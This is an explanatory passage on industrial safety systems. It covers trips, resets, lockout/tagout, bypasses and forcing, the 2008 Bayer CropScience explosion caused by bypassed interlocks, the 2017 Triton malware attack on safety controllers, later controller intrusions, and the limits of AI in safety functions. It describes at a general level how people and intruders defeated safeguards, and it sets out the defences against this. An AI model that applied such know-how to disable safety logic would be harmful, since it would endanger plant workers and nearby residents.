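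The emergency disconnect system was supposed to seal the well and free the rig from it. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, but command passed to the captain in an emergency. This split arose partly from a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered.

After the explosions, the subsea supervisor came to the bridge and said it was time to disconnect. The master said no. The well site leader, standing by the panel, told the supervisor to press the button, and the supervisor did, but there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the master asked for permission to disconnect, not having known that a master could order it alone.

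The US Coast Guard concluded that the confusion may have affected the decision. It probably made little difference by then, because the supervisor pressed the button without waiting for the argument to end. A clearer chain of command would have mattered more before the explosions, when the system might still have had hydraulic power.

The master decided to abandon the rig, but a visiting Transocean manager gave the order to launch the first lifeboat because the master wasn't there. The manager later launched the second, leaving ten people behind. Seven of them escaped on a raft, and the master and two others jumped into the sea. The crew had held regular emergency drills but had never practiced abandoning the rig because of a blowout.

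## Lockouts, resets and bypasses

Clause 11.2.7 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the feed to stay shut after the pressure vessel trips until there is a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. Most specifications have a person do the reset.

### Why a system may stop a plant but not restart it

The logic solver needs only a pressure reading above 15 bar to trip the vessel. A safe restart also depends on conditions that the pressure transmitters can't measure, such as whether someone has repaired the failed controller or whether a technician has opened the vessel to look inside.

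If the safety system reopened the feed by itself at 14 bar, the failed controller would still be holding its own valve wide open. The pressure would rise at 5 bar a minute and reach 15 bar again in 12 seconds. If it then took five minutes to fall back to 14 bar, the shutdown valve would have to close about 11 times an hour, although the specification assumed one demand in ten years. The valve might stick open each time. A manual reset prevents this cycle if the person looks for the cause before pressing the button.

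Some automatic restarts are acceptable. *Guidance on the safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), from Britain's Combustion Engineering Association (CEA), describes older boilers with two low-water trips. The first stops the burner, which restarts by itself once the water has risen, because a small dip may correct itself. If the water keeps falling, which suggests that something has broken, the second trip shuts the burner down and locks it out. An operator may restart it only after finding the cause, restoring the water and clearing the alarm. CEA warns that this arrangement may not be good enough for an unattended boiler.

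The guidance also requires the company to provide a way to shut down the boiler remotely if a competent operator can't reach it within a reasonable time. A locked-out boiler, however, can only be reset at the boiler. Operators must not keep trying to restart it, except as part of a controlled search for the fault.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Vital System Automation* (1988) likewise requires a manual reset after an automatic safety trip on automated ships. For some ships' boilers, the Code's *Specific control system requirements* also prohibit the air flow from increasing automatically after an emergency trip. The crew must clear the furnace manually, probably because a rush of air could turn unburnt fuel into an explosive mixture.

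Staying stopped can also be dangerous, since a ship without propulsion may drift aground. The ship rules therefore forbid an automatic trip that would shut down propulsion if restricting the machinery, for example by limiting its speed, would be a safe alternative.

In many plants, a reset clears the trip without restarting anything, and the operator then reopens the valve with a separate command.

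### Three things called lockout

Engineers use "lockout" for a controller state that prevents a restart, and sometimes for a lock that keeps a machine's door shut. Maintenance workers use it for the padlock they put on equipment before working on it. A different person or device releases each one.

| Kind of lockout | What it prevents | Who or what releases it | Example of a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
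| Controller lockout | Restart after a trip | A competent person, often at the equipment | EN 12953-6, for boilers |
| Guard locking | Opening a door while the machine is moving | The machine's controls, once the movement has stopped | EN ISO 14119, for machinery |
| Lockout/tagout | Anyone starting equipment that people are working on | The worker who applied the lock | OSHA 1910.147, in the United States |

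A burner controller is a common example of the first kind. If the flame goes out, it closes the fuel valves and won't relight the burner until someone resets it. An earlier edition of the British boiler guidance, reprinted in the trade journal PAPERmaking! (2019), allows a restart after lockout by manual reset "and by no other means". Lockout relays work similarly in electrical substations. Reconnecting a damaged transformer could set it on fire, so after a fault inside a transformer, the relay holds the circuit breakers open until someone resets the relay, usually by hand.

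Guard locking controls access to a machine rather than its restart. A saw blade may spin for a minute after the motor stops, so the door has to stay locked until the blade stops too. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, such a lock normally needs power to open, so the door stays locked in a power cut. Like the lock, the vessel's shutdown valve moves to its safe position without power, but a locked door can trap somebody inside, so the article suggests devices with an escape release.

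Lockout/tagout protects people during repairs. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets the rules. Before starting work, an authorised employee must isolate the equipment from its energy source, lock the isolating device in the safe position, release any stored energy and check that the isolation has worked. The isolating device must physically block the energy, as a hand-operated valve or a disconnect switch does, so push buttons and other control-circuit devices don't qualify.

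A technician who needs to climb into the vessel can't rely on the trip to keep the feed valve shut, because someone resetting the logic solver could reopen it. The technician might instead padlock a hand valve on the feed pipe or bolt a blank plate across the pipe.

Only the employee who applied the lock may remove it, unless that employee isn't available. In that case, the employer may have it removed under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by the employee. The employer must check that the employee has left the site, try to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work there. When a crew works together, each member adds a personal lock to a shared device, so the equipment stays off until the last person has finished, even if a manager thinks the job is complete.

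The OSHA rule doesn't cover normal production, except when an employee has to remove or bypass a safety device or reach into a danger zone. It also excludes some industries, including oil and gas drilling and the power stations and grids that electric utilities control.

### Bypasses and forced signals

A bypass leaves the plant running without some of its protection. A technician recalibrating the vessel's transmitters, for example, must bypass them first, because test pressures above 15 bar would trip the feed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows for this, but says designers should minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running. Besides key locks or passwords on bypass switches, clauses 11.7 and 11.8 require an alarm, an operating procedure or both to alert the operator that part of the safety system is in bypass. The rule is weak because a company can meet it with a procedure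 alone, and a note on paper is easier to miss at a shift change than an alarm that stays on the screen.

A bypass should also leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working, so that a person can take over from the bypassed function. With the transmitters in bypass, an operator can still watch a separate pressure gauge and press the shutdown button. But an operator responding to an alarm is normally credited with reducing risk tenfold at most, and the vessel's trip has to reduce it 500-fold. The button also won't stop the feed if someone has opened a pipe around the shutdown valve, because the feed can still flow through that pipe when the valve is closed.

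Forcing is a less formal way to bypass a signal. An engineer uses the programming software to make the logic solver treat the signal as fixed at some value, such as 10 bar, whatever the transmitter reads. An engineer can force almost any input or output, whereas a bypass switch affects only what its designers chose, and the engineer may forget to undo the force. Clause 11.8.4 therefore bars companies from building forcing into the safety program or the operating procedures. Maintenance staff may force a signal while the safety system stays in service, but only under procedures and access controls, and the system must announce the force or set off an alarm, as appropriate.

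Even a short bypass uses up much of the permitted risk. The vessel's trip may have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no more than 0.002, and its three transmitters have a PFD of about 0.0005. While the whole function is in bypass, its PFD is 1. If hazards are equally likely at any time and nothing else replaces the trip, the company can afford:

bypass time = (0.002 − 0.0005) × 8,760 hours ≈ 13 hours a year

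If somebody forgets to remove the bypass and it stays in place all year, only the relief valve protects the vessel from a failed controller. The vessel would then burst about once in 1,000 years, or 500 times as often as the company tolerates. The calculation also understates the risk of bypasses used during a start-up, when hazards are probably more likely than in steady running.

### Why operators can't edit the safety program

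Operators often see the safety system's status on the control system's screens, but clause 11.7.1.5 rules out changing the safety program from those screens. Otherwise, a fault in the control system could disable the protection against that same fault. An operator dealing with a troublesome trip could also raise the trip limit from 15 bar to 17 without review.

The clause does allow the control system to send the safety system specific values. For example, a plant that makes several products in the same vessel may need a different pressure limit for each recipe, which the operator may select. Equipment or procedures should confirm that the safety system has received the right selection. If operators select bypasses on the control system's screens and a failure there could stop the safety system from acting, the control system becomes safety-related.

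The engineering interface must not also serve as the operator interface, and it needs access security for each of its functions, including bypassing, testing and modifying the program. The company may have to disconnect it during normal operation so that a fault in it can't affect the safety system. This separation protects the plant only if the engineering interface is secure. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached a safety controller through an engineering workstation.

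The process standard leaves approval of program changes to the company. On US ships, the Code of Federal Regulations says that once the control or alarm logic has passed its verification tests, nobody may alter it without approval from the Coast Guard officer in charge of marine inspection.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, after staff bypassed the interlocks on its feed valve. The explosion killed two employees, and eight other people received treatment for possible chemical exposure. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The account below comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

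The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the remaining solvent as fuel. The breakdown gives off heat. To keep the reaction under control, operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate the solvent and heat it to 135°C before adding any methomyl. The methomyl would then break down as it arrived instead of building up.

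Interlocks kept the feed valve closed if the temperature was too low, the pressure too high or the circulation too weak. Operators said the heater could reach only about 130°C, so some bypassed the temperature interlock during start-ups. They opened the valve when the solvent was still 5 to 10 degrees too cool and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked before, and bypassing the interlock became a habit.

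In August 2008 the plant was restarting with a new control system and a new vessel. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator began feeding methomyl into the vessel, which was nearly empty because nobody had filled it with solvent. Problems upstream had made the feed far more concentrated than usual, but the staff hadn't reviewed the laboratory results that showed this.

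That evening the operators started the circulation pump, and the temperature began to climb. The operator at the controls thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the reaction. At about 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check it. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m.

Bypassing the safety interlocks required a password that operators weren't supposed to have. But supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety devices during start-up. The system could check that someone with authority had logged in, but not who was using the screen.

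The interlocks were also part of the control system. A 2005 hazard analysis had noted that this hazardous process had no separate safety system and that operators could make unauthorised program changes, but the team did not recommend better access control. The team also assumed that the interlocks would always be active, as did the designers of the pressure relief system. The relief system could handle only a percent or two of methomyl, but the vessel held at least 40%. Bypassing the interlocks therefore also made the relief system, nominally another layer of protection, useless.

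The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed poor training, an inadequate check before start-up and faulty equipment as well as the bypass, and thought that a proper handover between shifts would most likely have prevented the explosion. But the temperature interlock would have kept the valve closed despite these failures.

Stricter passwords alone would not have fixed the heater, which couldn't reach the temperature the interlock required. Bayer could have repaired the heater or, if an analysis showed it was safe, lowered the required temperature by a few degrees. A bypass let operators start at 130°C, but it removed the protection at every temperature, including the 60 to 65°C in the vessel that evening.

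After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended that the plant revise its procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during start-up. After the 2008 explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards.

### How often people defeat safeguards

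The best available figures come from factory machinery. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, by Germany's statutory accident insurers between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The combined figure for the chemical industry was 22.4%.

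Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. People most often defeated safeguards when troubleshooting, followed by setting up and repairing machines. As at Bayer, people tend to defeat a safeguard when it gets in the way of their work.

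These are estimates from people who chose to answer a survey advertised at trade fairs and on social media, not counts from inspections. They mostly concern guards such as interlocked doors, so they don't show how often refineries bypass trips. According to DGUV, an earlier German study put the share of affected machines at 37% or more. Most respondents to the newer survey also thought the practice had become less common, but the two figures come from different surveys and don't prove a decline.

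Even a much lower rate would matter in a process plant. If plants left one trip in 100 permanently bypassed, the average PFD across all their trips would be at least 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, however good the equipment was.

### Who holds each power

The table shows a typical division of the four powers over the vessel's shutdown. A company can specify a different division, and staff may not follow the specified one in practice. At Bayer, operators routinely used a blocking power that the company had reserved for others.

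| Power | Operator | Maintenance engineer | Control system | Safety system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start the shutdown | Yes, with the emergency button | Yes, with the same button | Can close its own feed valve; trips the safety system only if the specification provides for it | Yes, automatically |
| Block it | Only with a key or password, where procedures allow | Yes, with authorisation, for tests and repairs | No | Only under conditions written into its program |
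| End it | Yes, by resetting after checking the cause | Not usually, but can prevent a restart with a personal lock | No | No, unless the specification allows an automatic reset |
| Change its rules | No | Yes, through the engineering workstation, after the company approves the change | No, apart from selecting approved settings | No |

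## The Triton attack on a safety controller

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained the last power listed in that table, the ability to change the rules. They put malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan on the plant's logic solvers, also called safety controllers. It was the first publicly known malware built to tamper with a safety system. The plant shut down twice, apparently because of bugs in the malware, and there were no reported injuries.

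### The two shutdowns

The plant's safety system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), intruders broke into the plant's office and industrial networks, moved through them to the safety system, and used Triton against the controllers in June 2017 and again in August. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the intruders.

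The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which announced a US indictment in March 2022, reports two automatic emergency shutdowns. The refinery was out of action for several days, according to *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two partners.

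Julian Gutmanis, who helped to investigate, said at a security conference in 2019 that the June shutdown had at first looked like a mechanical failure. The mistake was understandable, since a trip with no visible hazard usually means broken equipment, but it gave the intruders two more months. According to the FBI, they got back into a file server even after the August attack to find out how the plant was responding.

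The security news site Dark Reading reported that Triton infected six emergency shutdown controllers, which monitored systems such as burner management and sulphur recovery. Burner management keeps unburnt fuel from collecting in a furnace and exploding. Sulphur recovery processes hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within minutes at high concentrations.

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch and accepts new programs when the key is in the "program" position, but not when it is in the "run" position. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the US industrial security company Dragos, found that the key was in the program position while the plant was operating. An official US advisory, reproduced by GCVE, confirms that the malware required the key to be in that position.

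These points do not all rest on equally good evidence.

| Point | Basis | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triton reached Triconex safety controllers, and the plant shut down automatically | US government and several security companies | Established |
| Bugs in the malware caused the controllers to detect an anomaly | FBI | Official finding |
| Two separate emergency shutdowns | US indictment and an investigator | Strong, but no court has tested it |
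| Key in the program position | Dragos | Well supported, since the malware needed it |
| Plant in Saudi Arabia | British government and US Treasury | Official |
| Plant was the Petro Rabigh complex | Press reports | Widely reported |
| A Russian state institute was responsible | US government | Official attribution, with no trial so far |
| The intruders meant to cause physical damage | US indictment and several analysts | Allegation and inference |

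### Why the plant tripped

The controllers tripped because they detected an internal fault. Neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice describes any danger in the process at the time.

Each controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, much as the vessel's three transmitters vote on the pressure. If one processor disagrees with the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service, according to Dragos. This guards against a random fault, such as a corrupted bit in memory. Safety controllers can also move their outputs to a safe state if all the processors fail.

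The shutdowns would normally count as spurious trips, but in hindsight they were justified, since the plant's protection was no longer trustworthy.

Dragos argued at the time that a breach of a safety system's security does not endanger anyone as long as the system still fails safe. That describes what happened in 2017, but it offers little reassurance, because the self-checks exist to catch accidental faults and caught a deliberate change because the change was itself faulty. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, treated the malware as fully functional in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) because it had no reason to think that the creators had left the bugs unfixed.

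### Starting a shutdown and preventing one

Anyone who can change a safety controller's rules can make it start a shutdown or prevent one. At the Saudi plant, intruders had this power. A company grants authority through specifications, reviews and signatures, but the logic solver runs whatever program is loaded on it. An intruder who can load a program therefore has, in practice, the authority that the company meant to give its engineers.

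People notice a false shutdown immediately, as happened twice at the plant in Saudi Arabia, but a disabled trip has no effect until the pressure rises and the system fails to respond. The indictment alleges that the conspirators wanted the safety system to work unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally".

A disabled trip does not burst a vessel by itself. ICS-CERT pointed out that safety systems don't directly control the process, so a degraded one will not make a healthy process misbehave. The danger comes from a second failure, which may be an accident or another attack. The numbers from the earlier vessel example show how much depends on which it is:

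| Situation | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip working | 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.01 | 2 bursts in a million years |
| Trip disabled, control system fails by chance | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 burst in 1,000 years |
| Trip disabled, somebody deliberately drives the pressure up | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 chance in 100 of a burst each time |

In the first two rows, the control system fails 0.1 times a year. That rate doesn't apply to the last row, because a person chooses when the failure happens. An intruder who can reach both systems also breaks the calculation's assumption that the layers fail independently. A safety integrity level (SIL) is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attack. A SIL 3 function has excellent figures for random hardware failure, but they would be the same whichever position the key was in.

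The relief valve remains in the last row, and it has no program to rewrite. A manual shutdown button that bypasses the logic solver would also still work, if someone realised it was needed. This independence is usually justified as a precaution against breakdowns, but it also helps against intruders.

Some hazards have no mechanical backup. A relief valve can protect a vessel from slowly rising pressure, but it can't stop a furnace full of unburnt fuel from exploding. The controllers in Saudi Arabia handled burner management, among other functions.

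### What the intruders wanted

Investigators found no program designed to wreck the plant, according to Dark Reading (2018), so analysts have had to infer the attackers' aim. They have proposed three main explanations.

Dragos at first thought attackers would most likely use such malware to shut a plant down, which takes much less knowledge than damaging it. Even an unexplained change in the safety system could keep a plant idle while staff worked out whether they could still rely on the system. To cause destruction, the intruders would have to know where removing one protection would let the process run out of control with no mechanical device to stop it. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this from a computer network alone.

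In an early commentary, the security training organisation SANS took the opposite view, that the intruders meant to prevent a safe shutdown so that a second attack could push the process into danger. Someone who only wanted a shutdown would have had little reason to spend months on the safety controllers, because the control system is easier to reach and offers many more ways to stop a plant. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial security, also told Dark Reading that there were easier ways to stop a plant.

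SANS also raised a third possibility, that the intruders may have been using the plant as a testing ground to develop a capability for later use there or elsewhere.

The second reading fits the evidence best. Within weeks of the Dragos report, the company's chief executive, Rob Lee, said that the intruders had made mistakes and had been moving towards removing the safety logic, not crashing the system. The FBI and the Department of Justice later took a similar view. But the companion attack on the control system that SANS predicted has never been publicly reported, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the intruders had planned a date for an attack or only wanted the ability to carry one out. The testing-ground theory is also compatible with an intention to do harm, because attackers who intend harm still have to test their capability somewhere.

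The accidental shutdowns do little to show that the intruders wanted to stop the plant. If that had been their goal, they would have achieved it in June and had no obvious reason to stay hidden and return in August.

### Attribution, sanctions and the indictment

In January 2018 David Atch of the security company CyberX made the first public guess about who was responsible, telling Dark Reading that Iran was probably behind the attack, partly because of timestamps in the code. Later that year the US firm FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow. The evidence included a professor at the institute and an internet address the institute used, according to Chemistry World. Later official findings also pointed to Russia.

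On 23 October 2020, the US Treasury's sanctions office blocked the institute's property under US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with it (OFAC, 2020). It acted under section 224 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, which covers significant activities that undermine cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. The formal notice doesn't mention Triton, but Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that the Treasury separately alleged the institute had built customised tools that enabled the attack.

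A federal grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the Department of Justice unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. It alleges that Gladkikh and unnamed co-conspirators hacked the refinery between May and September 2017. Between February and July 2018 they allegedly researched similar refineries in the United States and tried to hack the company that owned them, without success. The three charges are:

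- conspiracy to damage an energy facility, with a maximum sentence of 20 years
- attempting to damage an energy facility, also with a maximum of 20 years
- conspiracy to commit computer fraud, with a maximum of five years

The Department of Justice notes that an indictment is only an allegation and that defendants are presumed innocent. The US offered a reward of up to $10 million for information. CyberScoop reported that the US soon afterwards sanctioned Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director.

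American officials have not named the plant. The British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy notes that earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast.

### The key as a form of human confirmation

The trip on the pressure vessel works without human confirmation, but changes to the safety controller's program can be made to depend on a person. When the controller's key is in the run position, nobody can alter its logic over a network until someone walks to the cabinet and turns the key. Dragos thought that keeping the key in that position would have made the manipulation much less likely.

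ICS-CERT acknowledged that plants sometimes have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so the key can rarely stay in the run position permanently. Someone who expects to make another change the next day has a reason to leave it in the program position overnight.

Suppose engineers change the vessel's program twice a year and need four hours each time. If they turn the key back promptly, the controller accepts new programs for 8 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.1% of the time. The risk does not fall by the same proportion, because intruders don't choose their times at random and the engineering workstation is in use during those hours. The controller can also accept a program that the company has not approved while the key is set to allow changes. ICS-CERT described the key and its other recommendations as partial defences, none of which would stop the malware in every case.

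Several agencies recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in the program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and lock it away, and the FBI recommends regular audits of the keys. When the alarm appears, the operator could ask the engineer responsible whether an approved change is under way, and have the key turned back if it isn't.

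Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* argues that simple procedures and change control could prevent such attacks, usually at very little cost. This is fair for the controller's key switch but less convincing for the rest of the intrusion, since the intruders had already crossed two networks by the time the switch mattered.

### Separate networks and controlled workstations

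Dragos found that many plants put the safety controllers on the same network as the control system, although in theory a safety system has little or no connection to anything else. Sharing a network saves wiring and lets operators see safety readings on their normal screens. The alternatives are less convenient, but a shared network gives anyone who breaks into the control network a direct path to the safety controllers.

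| Arrangement | Effect on the plant's staff | What an intruder on the control network can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared network | Safety readings appear on normal screens, and engineers can work from elsewhere | The safety controllers |
| Read-only firewall, with the safety workstation behind it | Readings still appear, but engineers must go to the workstation to change the program | Only the permitted readings, unless the firewall has a weakness |
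| One-way gateway | Readings flow out, but the control system can't send anything back | Nothing through the gateway |
| Fully separate network | The control system can't use the safety sensors' readings | Nothing over the network |

For most plants, the second or third arrangement seems worth the extra walks to the workstation, because engineers change safety programs much less often than control programs. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. But a one-way link doesn't suit a plant where the control system has to send the logic solver a pressure limit for each recipe.

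Even when the safety network is separated from other networks, intruders could still change the logic through the engineering workstation, the one computer that is supposed to change it. The FBI advises companies never to connect the workstation to any network except the safety network, and to scan every disc or USB drive before using it there. CISA recommends letting workstations run only approved software. These precautions matter because the logic solver accepts changes from the workstation without checking whether they are legitimate. Requiring three signatures for a new trip point protects only against honest mistakes if intruders can get into the workstation.

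Dragos reported that later Triconex controllers check the identity of the computer that connects to them. According to SecurityWeek, Schneider Electric said at first that it had no evidence that the malware exploited a vulnerability in its products. But the FBI describes a vulnerability, which it says the company fixed in a version released in June 2018. In 2022, older versions were still in use, and the FBI warned that a similar attack could work against other manufacturers' safety systems.

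### Security in the standards

The standards had already begun to deal with deliberate attacks. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis finds that malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published the year before Triton, requires a security risk assessment of every safety system, whether or not such action is reasonably foreseeable.

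The assessment must list the equipment it covers, including anything connected to the safety system. It must describe the threats, both deliberate attacks and human errors, with their likelihood and possible consequences. It must cover every phase from design to maintenance and determine what further risk reduction the system needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to withstand the risks identified. A competent assessment of the vessel would cover who can connect to the logic solver, where the key is, and what happens if somebody changes the 15-bar limit without permission.

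The requirement is sound but general. It doesn't mandate a separate network or a key switch, and a company that assesses its risks poorly could accept a shared network as an ordinary business risk. Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because a company can look up how often pressure transmitters fail but has no comparable figures for attacks by foreign intelligence services.

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, is more specific. Companies divide a site into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and control the connections between them, called conduits. Part 3-2, from 2020, requires companies to put safety equipment in its own zone, physically or logically separate from the rest. If they can't separate it, they must treat the combined zone as safety-related. A plant that puts its safety controllers on the control network would then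 have to protect the entire network to the level required for safety equipment, which removes much of the saving from sharing the network.

The series also grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protects against |
| --- | --- |
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and few resources |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
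| SL 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Despite their similar names, these levels measure something different from safety integrity levels. SIL 2 is a range of failure probabilities, while SL 2 describes the kind of attacker a system should withstand. A company can't convert one into the other, so it needs to set both for the vessel's trip.

Recent official guidance is more basic, because many sites still lack simple protections. In May 2025, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies advised operators of industrial equipment to take it off the public internet, change default passwords, secure remote access, separate office networks from industrial ones, and practise running the plant by hand. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven US government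 bodies, repeats the advice to take equipment off the public internet. Nearly nine years after the attack in Saudi Arabia, it also advises owners of one manufacturer's controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position.

### Attacks since Triton

No public report up to December 2026 appears to describe another intrusion that took over a separate safety system. In April 2019 FireEye said the group behind Triton had broken into a second, unnamed industrial site, but did not report tampering with safety controllers there.

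The closest case since then is the campaign described in that 2026 advisory. Since at least March 2026, a group that the agencies link to Iran has disrupted programmable controllers at American water, energy and local government sites. The intruders changed or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified the values on operators' screens. The changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted.

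As in the Triton attack, outsiders blocked emergency actions by using the power to change the rules. But the advisory names general-purpose controllers, not dedicated safety controllers, which many small sites lack. If a waterworks keeps its high-pressure shutdown in the same controller that runs the pumps, as Bayer did with its interlocks, an intruder can create a hazard and remove the protection against it by reaching just one device.

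The intruders also needed less skill than those in Saudi Arabia. They found controllers that were open to the internet and connected to them using the manufacturers' own programming software. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the same campaign. According to IntelFusions' summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the intruders spent 18 months building up rented servers for the campaign and also targeted sites in Britain. They probably used standard engineering tools, so their connections could look like an engineer's ordinary work.

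In August 2026, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that intruders were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers at American industrial sites. The warning also covers a range of Siemens safety controllers (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). The activity has mainly been reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*).

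## Whether AI may make the safety decision itself

A company could replace the fixed trip rule in its logic solver with an AI model trained on data. Neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 bans this outright, though each has one narrow provision against AI. The larger obstacle is that both standards call for engineers to specify what a safety function does before they build it.

### Why learned models fit badly

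The pressure vessel's trip closes the feed when any two of three transmitters read above 15 bar. An engineer can trace that rule from the hazard analysis to the program and test it at 14.9 and 15.1 bar. A neural network contains no such rule to check. Its developers run it on examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers they want.

The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued in full. TR 5469 notes that training data takes the place of the specification, so nobody can trace a particular behaviour to a stated requirement. Training examples that developers add to deal with one hazard can also change how the model responds to another, whereas changing one trip point in an ordinary program normally leaves the other functions unchanged.

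Emergencies are also scarce in the training data. The vessel's designers expect one demand in ten years, so ten years of plant records may include one emergency or none. Developers can add simulated emergencies, but only those they have thought of.

Testing can't easily make up for the missing specification. The vessel's trip needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002 or better. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need n emergencies in a row without a failure, where:

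(1 − 0.002)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 1,500

At one demand every ten years, 1,500 demands would take 15,000 years, so the tests would have to come from a simulator. The result would hold only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones. A conventional trip would need just as many tests if engineers relied on testing alone, but they can work out what its program does at every pressure and need statistics mainly for the hardware.

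A model that keeps learning after installation changes its own rules without the analysis and approval that IEC 61511 requires. Freezing the model avoids this, but it may then become outdated as the plant ages or its feedstock changes.

### The clause in IEC 61511

Clause 11.5.5.6 of the 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, requires a formal assessment of certain logic solvers. One of the things the assessment must show is that the system "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration", the second of which means software that rearranges itself while running. The clause applies only if all of the following are true:

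- The device is a logic solver, not a sensor or a valve.
- The company justifies using it by its record in service, which the standard calls "prior use". This is typically a general-purpose industrial controller that someone has configured for safety work.
- The safety function is SIL 2.

At SIL 1 the standard doesn't require this assessment, and at SIL 3 companies can't accept a logic solver on prior use. At every level up to SIL 3, clause 11.5.2.1 also allows companies to use a controller that meets IEC 61508 instead of relying on prior use. A company that wrote a neural network in a general-purpose language such as C would have to take this route anyway. The acoustic leak detector with a neural network, mentioned in the section on fire and gas, is a sensor, so the clause doesn't cover it.

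The restriction makes sense for prior use, because a controller's good record is evidence about the future only if the controller keeps behaving the same way, and software that learns or rearranges itself may not.

No freely available source confirms that the 2016 edition, the one in force, still contains the sentence on AI. A company that wants to rely on the restriction, or to argue that it was removed, would need to check the text of that edition.

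### "Not recommended" in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508 lists design techniques and grades each one for each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer can still use the technique, but should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. The row covers fault correction, meaning AI that anticipates or corrects faults in the system, with no mention of a model that decides whether to trip. In the standard's description of the technique, the AI's rules come from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s better than a neural network.

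The rest of the standard would be harder for a learned trip to meet. An annex to TR 5469 reviews each technique in the standard's software tables. Many can be used for AI, including functional testing and analysing the effects of a change. But coding standards are very difficult to apply to a trained model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

The 2010 edition is still current, so the "not recommended" grade stands. TR 5469 lists that row as under review for a future edition.

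### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by what it does in the plant and by how well engineers can check it. The table lists its six usage levels with invented examples.

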